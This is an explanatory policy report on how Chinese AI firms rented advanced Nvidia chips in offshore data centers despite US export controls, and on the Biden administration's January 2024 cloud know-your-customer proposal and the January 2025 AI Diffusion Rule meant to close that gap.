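# The Biden administration's attempts to close the offshore compute loophole for Chinese AI firms

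## What the loophole was: renting chips that Chinese firms could not buy

Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to send the most advanced AI chips to China, which officials refuse by default. For four years after that, a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, in a data center in Malaysia, Singapore or Japan, usually without breaking US law. This gap is the offshore compute loophole. The Biden administration tried twice to close it. In January 2024 it proposed that US cloud companies check who their foreign customers are, and in January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which rationed chips by country. The government never applied either one, and in November 2026 the Trump administration replaced the AI Diffusion Rule with one that targets renting directly.

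### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The American case for controlling AI chips is mostly military. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022), which writes and enforces export controls, listed weapons of mass destruction, military modernization and human rights abuses as the uses it wanted to prevent. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS put more weight on the AI models trained on the chips. It argued that these models could speed up military decisions, recognize targets and help guide hypersonic missiles.

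An exporter who wants to ship a controlled item to a restricted destination has to apply to BIS for a license. BIS announces in advance whether it will presume approval or denial. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the license unless officials find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless they find a reason to approve, which in practice is close to a ban. A license exception lets exporters who meet its conditions ship without a license. The 2023 rule created one for some weaker chips, which sellers could ship to China if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days.

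The first rule, issued in October 2022, required a license to export certain chips to China, with a presumption of denial for nearly all of them (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). It applied to a chip only if the chip was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by making versions for China with slower connections. BIS concluded that some chips outside the rule could train AI models nearly as well as those it covered, and in October 2023 it dropped the connection-speed test.

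The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement to a few dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because chips sold there might end up in China. BIS presumed approval for most buyers in those countries. Malaysia and Singapore were not on the list, so a Malaysian company could buy any number of Nvidia's best chips without a license.

### How the rules measure a chip

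The unit, total processing performance (TPP), is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If a chip handles several number formats, the highest result counts.

The H100, Nvidia's main AI chip when officials were drafting these measures, does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 is about 15,800. It does twice as many on 8-bit numbers, about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 is also about 15,800. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it does more operations on less precise numbers.

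The 2023 rule put the strictest controls on any data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 could also fall under these controls if its performance per square millimeter of silicon was high enough. Without that second test, a buyer could have wired together more small chips instead. Milder controls started at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with moderate performance per square millimeter. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, and its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold.

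### Why renting is not an export

Export controls apply when an item leaves the United States, moves from one foreign country to another, or is transferred to a new user or use within a country. When a company in Shanghai rents an H100 in Malaysia, it sends data to the data center, gets back a trained model, and pays the operator, but the chip stays where it is.

BIS took this view well before anyone worried about AI chips. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces it to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that a company selling computing capacity is not the exporter of what its customers produce with it. In a 2014 opinion, BIS added that customers who use software in the cloud without downloading it do not receive an export of that software. Both opinions answered particular questions and were not meant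 as rules for AI training. Still, BIS kept its position, and in January 2026 Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) stated that BIS does not treat cloud computing services as exports. BIS does restrict some conduct that involves no shipment, such as Americans' support for foreign weapons of mass destruction programs, but ordinary commercial AI training is very different from that.

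### Four ways to reach a chip

People often run together several things that the law treats quite differently.

Selling chips to a Chinese company for its own data center in Malaysia has required a license since November 17, 2023. The 2023 rule requires a license anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the chips are going to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied a presumption of denial to such buyers. It said it was worried that Chinese companies would set up data centers abroad and continue training models there, so this route was closed, on paper, before either of the Biden measures appeared. The requirement's status later came into some doubt because the Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the strongest chips to a different part of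 the regulations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains, and BIS then stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement still stood. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that it still applied because it was older than the Diffusion Rule.

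If a Chinese company rents chips that a US cloud provider keeps in Virginia, nothing has been exported. If the chips are in Singapore, the provider exported them, but to its own data center, which required no license in 2023 and 2024.

A Chinese company could rent chips from a Malaysian or Singaporean operator. The operator was not Chinese, so the headquarters test did not apply to its purchase under the usual reading, which treated the operator rather than its customer as the chips' end user. Neither the purchase nor the rental needed a license. This was the simplest form of the loophole, and the only US company that had to be involved was the one that sold the chips.

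*Smuggling chips into China* is already a crime, but smugglers are hard to catch. A trader buys the chips in Malaysia, perhaps through a shell company, and ships them on. A company may be suspected of smuggling while also renting out chips lawfully. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes how Alibaba gets access to Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm that US authorities are investigating for possibly diverting chips.

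### Could BIS have restricted renting anyway?

Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate's bill on the subject, said in a statement quoted by Latham & Watkins that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model by remote access. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an assessment for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, disagrees in the case of foreign data centers. BIS licenses the export of the chip, so it can attach conditions to that license, including conditions on who may use the chip later. It has since done something similar for certain chips going to China itself. License terms that appeared in the Federal Register in January 2026 require the recipient to screen its customers and keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

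McCormick and Tan disagree less than they seem to, because McCormick is discussing a license for the rental and Tan a condition on the export of the chip. But such a condition has to be attached to a license, and in 2023 and 2024 a Malaysian operator could buy H100s without one. BIS would first have had to extend licensing to Malaysia, as the Diffusion Rule later did, or write an end-use control, which requires a license depending on what the exporter knows the buyer will do with the item. Neither approach would cover a data center inside the United States because, as Tan points out, a sale to a US company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

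In November 2026 BIS chose an end-use control without waiting for Congress. This is decent evidence that BIS had always had power over foreign data centers, although Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle most of this by adding "remote access" to the list of things BIS may regulate, license and punish. The term covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) prints the bill in full. Representative Bill Huizenga said in the debate, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either."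 The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, and in March 2026 it was waiting in the Senate Banking Committee. An earlier version had passed the House in September 2024 and stalled in the Senate.

The bill bans nothing by itself, since BIS would still have to write rules specifying which chips, customers and uses need a license. Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that the bill concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text that passed refers to any foreign person. The bill most clearly adds to BIS's power over data centers in the United States, where the agency has little authority today.

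### The evidence that companies rented

The public evidence was fairly limited when the Biden administration acted. In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a Chinese voice recognition company that Washington had blacklisted in 2019, was renting access to Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. Its sources were two anonymous staffers, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* cited the case as an example of how long-term rental could substitute for buying. The Financial Times also described AI-Galaxy, a cloud company in Shanghai that had bought its chips before the controls began. A rule about foreign data centers would not have affected it.

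BIS wrote in October 2023 that "credible open source reporting" showed Chinese companies using data centers outside China that held controlled chips, but it did not name the companies. In the same document, it asked cloud providers how they would recognize a customer developing a large AI model, a step toward the January 2024 proposal.

The more detailed accounts came after Biden left office. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described engineers from an unnamed Chinese company who flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and used about 300 rented servers there. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 2,400 chips, or some 38 million TPP if they were H100s.

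In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their newest models in Southeast Asia. This too rests on anonymous sources, whom TechSpot describes as people with direct knowledge of the deployments. They said that the shift had accelerated since April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, and that the companies leased from non-Chinese operators. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that they used H20s, while TechSpot describes high-end chips like those in American clouds. TechSpot's version seems more likely, since a company training abroad has little reason to settle for a chip with less than a sixth of the H100's TPP.

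By May 2026, Tan could list many more cases. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to the Wall Street Journal. Tencent had signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 B200s, Blackwell chips with a little over twice the TPP of an H100. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted US technology through foreign clouds, though they may not have obtained it. The Next Web's account of Alibaba and Megaspeed is better supported than most because it relies on documents that Bloomberg reviewed. The documents show a Singaporean shell company between the two, under a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owns.

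The importance of any single rental is harder to judge. Tan relays the argument that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adjust a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That may be right for the largest models of 2026, but it looks too strong as a general claim. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which are much weaker than Blackwells, to train V3, a model released in December 2024 that was competitive with good American ones.

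Far less is known about renting from American companies. Osawa and Holmes reported in The Information article *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese customers, including AI start-ups, Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably also rent inside the United States, but that most prefer third countries, where Washington has less legal and practical ability to monitor them.

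## Identifying the customer: the January 2024 proposal for US cloud providers

The Biden administration first tried to close the loophole with a proposed reporting rule for American cloud companies. BIS published it on January 29, 2024, as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have required US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which rent out computing power, storage and networking, to identify their foreign customers and tell the government when one trained a large AI model. It is called the KYC proposal after the similar "know-your-customer" (KYC) rules that banks have long followed.

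### Two executive orders

The older of the proposal's two legal bases was Executive Order 13984, which did not concern AI. President Trump signed it on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office. It required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo 2024) connects the order to the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers linked to Russia got into US government networks partly through Microsoft's cloud services. Hackers can rent an American server, drop it and rent another before investigators catch up, and a foreign reseller may have no record of who they were. Commerce asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21, but the effort stalled when the industry pushed back.

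In Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, President Biden revived the idea and extended it to AI. He directed the Commerce Department to make US providers report whenever a foreign person uses their services to train a large model that could help with hacking. He also directed it to extend the identity checks to the providers' foreign resellers. Both orders rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most US sanctions.

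BIS officially justified the proposal as a response to cyber misuse and placed it outside the export control regulations. In the press release, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, said the aim was to keep malicious foreign actors from "using our own cloud infrastructure to undermine our national security interests."

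Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo talked more openly about chips. In a Reuters interview carried by NDTV, she named China among those who should not be training models on American clouds. She said the government controls chip exports, but "those chips are in American cloud data centers," so it also had to think about "closing down that avenue." At an event the same day, according to Caixin's *U.S. Wants Cloud Firms to Report Foreign Users Building AI* (2024), she said cloud companies would have to "tell us every time" a foreign customer trained a large language model on their servers. Allison and Triolo also think the proposal was partly a response to Chinese companies renting chips. They are probably right, but its text gave Commerce much less power over Chinese AI training than that motive would suggest.

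### What a provider would have had to do

Each US provider would have needed a written customer identification program. Before opening an account, it had to work out whether the customer was foreign. From foreign customers it had to collect:

- name and address, including the places from which they would use the service
- means and source of payment
- email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses they used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access.

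The provider then had to verify the customer's identity, using documents or other methods of its choice, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It had to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

The same checks applied to the customer's beneficial owners, meaning any individual who owned at least 25 percent of it or had "substantial control" over it. Because only individuals counted, a shell company owned by a large listed company might have named a director as its beneficial owner without mentioning its parent.

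Foreign resellers of a US provider's services needed identification programs too, and the US provider was responsible for them. If Commerce asked for a reseller's program, the provider had ten days to hand it over. If a reseller failed to fix known problems, the provider had to end the relationship within 30 days.

The proposal required each provider to certify its customer identification program to Commerce every year and to submit a list of its foreign resellers, the number of accounts it had been unable to verify, and a description of how it detected large training runs. A provider with a good enough program for preventing abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, but it would still have to report AI training.

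Under the proposal, providers had to file the training report within 15 days after a covered transaction, or after learning of one. A reseller had 15 days to report to its US provider, which had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by choosing not to investigate. A transaction was covered even if it only could result in the training of a covered model. In one of BIS's examples, a US company would have had to file a report if it invested in a foreign start-up partly by giving it cloud credits and had reason to believe that the start-up would use them to train a covered model.

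The report had to include the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations in the training run, its start and end dates, the type of AI chip, and the customer's precautions against theft of the finished model. It did not have to include the chips' location, which is odd given the interest in offshore data centers, but BIS could have asked for it afterwards.

Breaking the rules could have led to a civil penalty of $250,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For willful violations, the maximum was a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

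### Which models counted

BIS postponed the most important part of the AI provisions, the technical conditions a cloud provider would need to determine whether a particular customer's training run counts. The proposal covered models with the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model," or other "technical parameters of concern," whose capabilities could aid or automate parts of a cyberattack. A dual-use foundation model is one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious security risk or that someone could easily modify to do so. BIS promised to publish the technical conditions in separate interpretive rules, and said they might include a threshold for the computing power used in training.

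Order 14110 contained a stopgap test that applied until Commerce set its own conditions. A model counted if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations, on a cluster at a single site that could do 10²⁰ operations per second. This was a very high bar. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments). At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, its training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a thirtieth of the threshold. Meeting the cluster condition would take about 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic. Tencent's later deal in Japan for 15,000 B200s, one of the largest rentals reported so far, is equivalent to perhaps 35,000 H100s. Commerce could have set a lower bar, and would have needed to if it wanted most Chinese training to be reported.

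### Three rentals in Malaysia

The proposal covered US companies and their foreign branches, wherever the servers stood. If a Chinese company rented H100s in Malaysia directly from an American company, the American company would have to verify the customer's identity and report a large training run. This would apply even if a Malaysian company owned the building, since one of BIS's examples has a US company using servers in someone else's facility. But BIS said explicitly that a US provider's foreign subsidiary did not count as a US provider. A rental would therefore seem to fall outside the proposal if a Malaysian subsidiary owned the servers and signed the contract, though the rules for foreign resellers would apply if the subsidiary merely resold its parent's service. Commenters had asked BIS in 2021 to leave subsidiaries out, and doing so gave American providers a fairly easy way around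 the rule.

The proposal also applies if the Chinese company rents through an independent Malaysian reseller of the American provider. The reseller would have to check the customer's identity and report the training run to the provider. The provider would have to stop supplying a reseller that persistently fails to report.

The proposal does not cover a Malaysian-owned operator that bought its own Nvidia chips, even though the chips are American, because the operator is not a US person, no American owns the service, and the service does not run in the United States. The proposal therefore does not address the simplest form of the loophole. The rule of November 2026 does cover this operator. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a license to export the chips if the exporter knows that the data center will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies.

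Even in the two cases the proposal covered, the Chinese company could have continued training, because the provider would have had to file a report but not wait for permission.

Commerce could stop a customer only by imposing one of two "special measures," which banned or restricted accounts for a particular foreign person or for people in a particular country. To act against a person, it first had to find reasonable grounds to conclude that the person had a pattern of using US cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of offering services that others used that way. To act against a country, it had to find a significant number of such people there. The proposal defined malicious cyber activity as attempts to compromise computer systems, networks or the data on them, which did not include training a commercial chatbot or a model that recognizes military targets.

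The special measures would also have been slow to take effect. BIS wrote in its explanation that they would take effect after 30 days, but the text of the rule gave providers at least 180 days to comply. Measures expired after 365 days unless Commerce extended them, so they might have bound providers for only about six months. Commerce could also have referred a transaction to a separate review program, but that program was designed to protect American networks from foreign adversaries, and it is doubtful that Commerce could have used it against a Chinese customer renting chips in Malaysia.

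### The objections

Comments were due on April 29, 2024. An agency normally answers comments when it issues the final rule, but BIS never issued one, so its only replies are those in the proposal, which respond to comments from 2021. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the proposal and found "a number of fatal flaws." The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, supported the goal but expected the measures to be ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024).

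BIS estimated that the rule would cost the whole industry between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because BIS did not know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. It assumed that checking a customer would take 20 minutes and cost $39, and that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 relevant accounts a year. The upper figure of 1,000 accounts looks far too low for Amazon or Microsoft, and BIS counted only new accounts, although it also wanted information on existing customers. To limit the burden, it let providers design their own programs and let small resellers adopt their supplier's program. It also expected to give companies a year to comply.

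The privacy complaint was partly about how much data providers would have to hold. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* points out that the rules for banks' identification programs do not require payment sources or internet addresses. The law firm also expected providers to put American customers through much of the same process, because they would have to establish who was foreign. BIS had dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, and it required providers to restrict access to the records. BIS also wrote that European privacy law either did not protect the information or exempted it, without saying which. That would probably not have satisfied the European activists who Allison and Triolo expected might use the rule to challenge data transfers to the United States.

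In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called customer identification an important step but urged BIS to clarify the vague AI provisions. The provisions would also be hard to apply. A cloud provider can see that a customer is using thousands of chips, but it often cannot see what model the customer is training or how, so it would have to rely on what the customer tells it. BIS planned to address these problems through the interpretive rules it had promised, and it asked for suggestions about warning signs.

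Fortune (2024) reported that US cloud providers feared losing ground to foreign competitors if allied countries did not adopt similar rules. Commenters had made a similar point about the special measures in 2021, and BIS responded by requiring the Secretary to weigh the competitive damage before imposing one. That requirement does not address the loss of customers who leave because of the routine checks and reports. I2Coalition and its members had a commercial interest in this argument, but it is also a good security argument, because a Chinese company that did not want Washington to know about its training run could move to the Malaysian operator and use the same chips. Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted BIS to delay the AI reporting until allies had agreed to complementary rules, which would have addressed at least some of this problem.

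No allied government seems to have objected formally. The closest thing to an objection that Allison and Triolo describe is a report to President Emmanuel Macron by a group of French AI experts, who warned that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance." The concern is understandable, because the reporting duty applied to all foreigners, including a French start-up training on Amazon's servers. Allison and Triolo thought US officials could reply that only a handful of foreign companies could afford to train the models covered by the rule, and that most of the leading developers in friendly countries had already agreed to share similar information voluntarily. They preferred a system in which developers report to their own governments, which then exchange selected information.

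### What became of the proposal

Allison and Triolo expected final rules by the end of 2024 and thought complaints from industry and allies were unlikely to stop them. But Biden left office without finishing the rule, although BIS added a warning sign for cloud providers to the AI Diffusion Rule a week before he left. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Order 14110, including its instruction to require reports on AI training.

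*Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), a White House notice of March 24, 2026, still lists Trump's own Order 13984 among the measures in effect. The KYC proposal appears to be dormant. FR Tracker, a third-party site that follows federal rules, shows no final rule matching *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), though this is fairly weak evidence. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), amends the export control regulations and does not change the part of the federal regulations where the KYC rule would have gone. Commerce could still finalize the identity checks under Order 13984, but it would probably need new authority to bring back the AI reports.

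## Rationing the chips: the AI Diffusion Rule's tiers, caps and data center authorizations

The KYC proposal would not have covered a Malaysian company that bought its own Nvidia chips and rented them to Chinese customers. The AI Diffusion Rule did cover such a company, because a seller would have needed a license to ship it the chips. The rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was an interim final rule, so it took legal effect on January 13, 2025, before BIS had considered public comments. BIS gave exporters until May 15 to comply with most of it.

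### Three groups of countries

The Diffusion Rule extended the license requirement for the most advanced chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three groups to decide who would get the chips. Journalists and lawyers call these groups tiers, though the regulations don't use the word and refer instead to lists of countries.

The top tier was the United States and 18 partners: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and 12 European countries (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland). A license exception let companies from these countries buy as many chips as they liked for use there. The White House exaggerated slightly when it wrote in a fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that "no restrictions" applied to these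 sales. Buyers had to certify that, without permission from BIS, they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group or rent them to such companies to train the most advanced models.

The bottom tier was China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and BIS kept its presumption of denial for them. Nearly all other countries were in the middle tier, including Malaysia and Singapore. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) notes that this tier also included Israel and some members of NATO and the European Union. BIS would presume approval for buyers in a middle-tier country until the country reached a cap, and refuse them after that. Every middle-tier country had the same cap, so India's was no larger than Iceland's. Malaysia had the same cap too, although CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes it as having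 been on track to become the world's third-largest data center country by 2026.

A company's treatment under the rule depended on where it was headquartered as well as where the chips were located. A Singaporean company building a data center in Germany could not use the top-tier exception, but if the company applied for a license, BIS would presume approval. BIS would presume denial for a Chinese company building there.

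It is less clear how the cap would have applied to an American company building in Malaysia under an ordinary license. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) lists such applications under a presumption of approval, without mentioning the cap. But BIS's question-and-answer document, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, says that chips licensed to any company without special status would count against the host country's cap. If both are right, American companies could have used up Malaysia's allowance without being bound by it.

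### How many chips

The cap for each middle-tier country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined, equivalent to 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. A government could get its cap raised to as much as double by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. The White House described these assurances as arrangements on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

The cap was a running total, so a country that used it all in 2025 would get no more ordinary licenses until 2028 unless BIS raised the cap. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count toward the cap and needed no new license to stay where they were, so the operators who had bought H100s in 2023 and 2024 could have kept renting them out.

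A separate exception for small orders let a buyer outside the bottom tier receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license and without using up its country's cap. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not get a larger allowance by setting up subsidiaries. The White House expected the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders to qualify.

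The table converts the main limits into H100s and Nvidia's newer B200s, which have about 36,000 TPP each. It includes the allowances for data center operators with national validated end user (NVEU) status, an advance approval from BIS.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| Middle-tier country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 22,000 |
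| The same, with full government assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| NVEU, per company and country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 18,000 |
| NVEU, fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| NVEU, fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 | 119,000 |
| NVEU, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 141,000 |

Officials usually quoted the caps in chips, but BIS set them in total processing performance, so the number of chips they allowed would fall with each new generation. A country would get the same computing power whether it filled its cap with B200s or H100s. But it would fall behind the United States, because its cap was fixed for three years while American developers were buying more computing power every year. Tencent's later deal for 15,000 B200s in Japan, a top-tier country with no cap, would have used more than two-thirds of Malaysia's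 cap.

### Data centers approved in advance

The country caps mattered much less to companies with validated end user (VEU) status, which could receive chips without a license for each shipment. BIS already had a VEU program for approved companies in China and India, and it opened the program to data centers on October 2, 2024, through *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). At that point BIS had not publicly named any data center that qualified, according to Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024). The Diffusion Rule divided the data center program into a national and a universal version.

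Companies from any country outside the bottom tier could apply for NVEU status, but they needed a separate approval for each country where they wanted to build. A company's allowance started at 40,000 H100s and grew to 320,000 by 2027, and these chips did not count against the country's cap. One approved company could therefore have had more than six times as many chips in Malaysia as all the buyers there with ordinary licenses combined. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set the allowances to keep each company's cluster about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

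The rule is inconsistent about what the host government had to do. One passage states that BIS "may" seek assurances from that government before granting NVEU status, but another requires an agreement between that government and the United States for companies from the middle tier. Under the stricter version, a Malaysian operator could not have become an NVEU until its government had made such an agreement.

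Universal (UVEU) status was for companies from the top tier, such as Amazon or Microsoft. One approval would let a company build anywhere outside the bottom tier, if it gave BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new site. BIS aimed to decide on complete applications within 30 days.

In return, the company had to keep most of its computing power at home or in allied countries. It could put no more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 250,000 outside the top tier, including up to 70,000 in Malaysia, which is more than Malaysia's entire cap. Once it reached the 7 percent limit there, it would have had to add about 13 chips elsewhere for each one it added in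 Malaysia.

### What operators had to promise

Both kinds of VEU had to meet the same conditions. Their data centers had to comply with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for commercial cloud services, and pass an outside assessment every year. Server areas could not have windows. Each site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators had until January 2026 to meet the main security requirements.

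They also had to report twice a year how many advanced chips they had and where. An NVEU applicant had to explain how it would verify that its chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers, since signals would take longer if a chip had been moved far away.

The limits on Chinese involvement were fairly strict. An operator could not have ties to Chinese military or intelligence bodies. It had to report Chinese shareholders and lenders, except for very small stakes in some listed companies, and BIS would assess whether these investments and loans gave anyone in China control or influence. It also had to stop depending on Chinese companies for advanced chips and networking equipment. People who had worked for the Chinese government or military could not enter the data center unescorted.

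The rule covered customers less thoroughly than owners, suppliers and staff. An NVEU had to give BIS a list of its customers when it applied and an updated list every six months, but a UVEU did not. An American cloud company with UVEU status could therefore have rented chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company without naming it to BIS.

Two conditions limited what customers could do. The operator had to make sure its chips did not support the Chinese military or intelligence services. Without permission, it also could not train certain advanced models outside the top tier, or rent out computing power to a company headquartered outside that tier for training them. But the rule expressly allowed customers to rent chips for inference (running a finished model). BIS would prohibit that only if it put equivalent restrictions on data centers in the United States. Customers could also fine-tune an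 advanced model, as long as this took no more than a quarter of the operations used for its original training.

CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows that these conditions were still in the federal regulations in August 2026, more than a year after BIS stopped enforcing the rule.

### Controlled model weights

The training condition depended on a new category of controlled goods, ECCN 4E091. It covered a model's unpublished weights, the numbers it learns in training, if training took at least 10²⁶ operations. It excluded unpublished models trained with fewer operations than would be needed to match the best published model. The threshold would therefore rise as open models improved, and a Chinese developer could have raised it for everyone by publishing a sufficiently strong model.

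Exporters needed a license to send controlled weights abroad, and BIS would presume denial if the recipient was headquartered outside the top tier. These rules applied even to weights that a foreign company had trained outside the US, if the chips it used were subject to US export controls, as nearly all advanced AI chips are. Gibson Dunn called the scope of this claim "breathtaking" and doubted that all foreign developers would learn of it, or comply if they did.

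BIS paired the new category with a "red flag" warning for cloud providers. A provider helping to train a controlled model for a company from outside the top tier was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights. If the customer did, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. Otherwise the provider might be guilty of aiding a violation. Unlike the VEU conditions, the warning also applied to operators without special status.

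Some lawyers seem to have read this too broadly, as closing the loophole. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* argues that the category and the warning together amounted to a restriction on cloud services for Chinese companies. Gibson Dunn goes further and describes the license exceptions as conditional on not renting AI computing power to users from the bottom tier. But the top-tier exception restricted rentals only for training controlled models, and the exception for small orders had no rental condition.

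### A worked example: 300 servers in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company buys 300 servers with eight H100s each (about 38 million TPP) and rents them all to a Chinese AI company, much like the case the Wall Street Journal later reported.

Under the Diffusion Rule, the seller would have had to apply for a license, attach the purchase order and calculate the order's total TPP. The order would have used less than 5 percent of Malaysia's cap, so BIS would have presumed approval unless earlier buyers had nearly exhausted the cap. The headquarters test would not have applied to a Malaysian buyer, and renting out the chips would still not have counted as an export.

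The company might have avoided needing a license by splitting its order across two years. The exception for small orders didn't cover 300 servers in one year, but its limit reset every January, so the company could have bought 212 servers in December and the other 88 a few weeks later. It would have had to certify that it was within the limit, and the seller would have had to notify BIS before any shipment of about 200 H100s or more. BIS would then have known about the purchase, but not about the Chinese customer.

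The controls on model weights would not have helped either. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, a typical rate for large training runs using 16-bit numbers, 2,400 H100s would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ operations. They could perform the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek's V3 in about six weeks. The Chinese company could therefore have trained a model of V3's size every couple of months, each far below the threshold, and the operator would have had no reason to act on the warning sign.

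If the operator had been an NVEU, BIS would at least have found the Chinese company on the operator's customer list. But this training would have broken the rule's conditions only if it supported the Chinese military or intelligence services, or some other prohibited use. BIS could impose extra requirements on an NVEU because of the risks in a particular country, and it could write a condition about customers into an ordinary license, which it could not do for Malaysia in 2024. The regulations did not set such a condition for ordinary licenses, though, and a company using the small-order exception would not have had a license.

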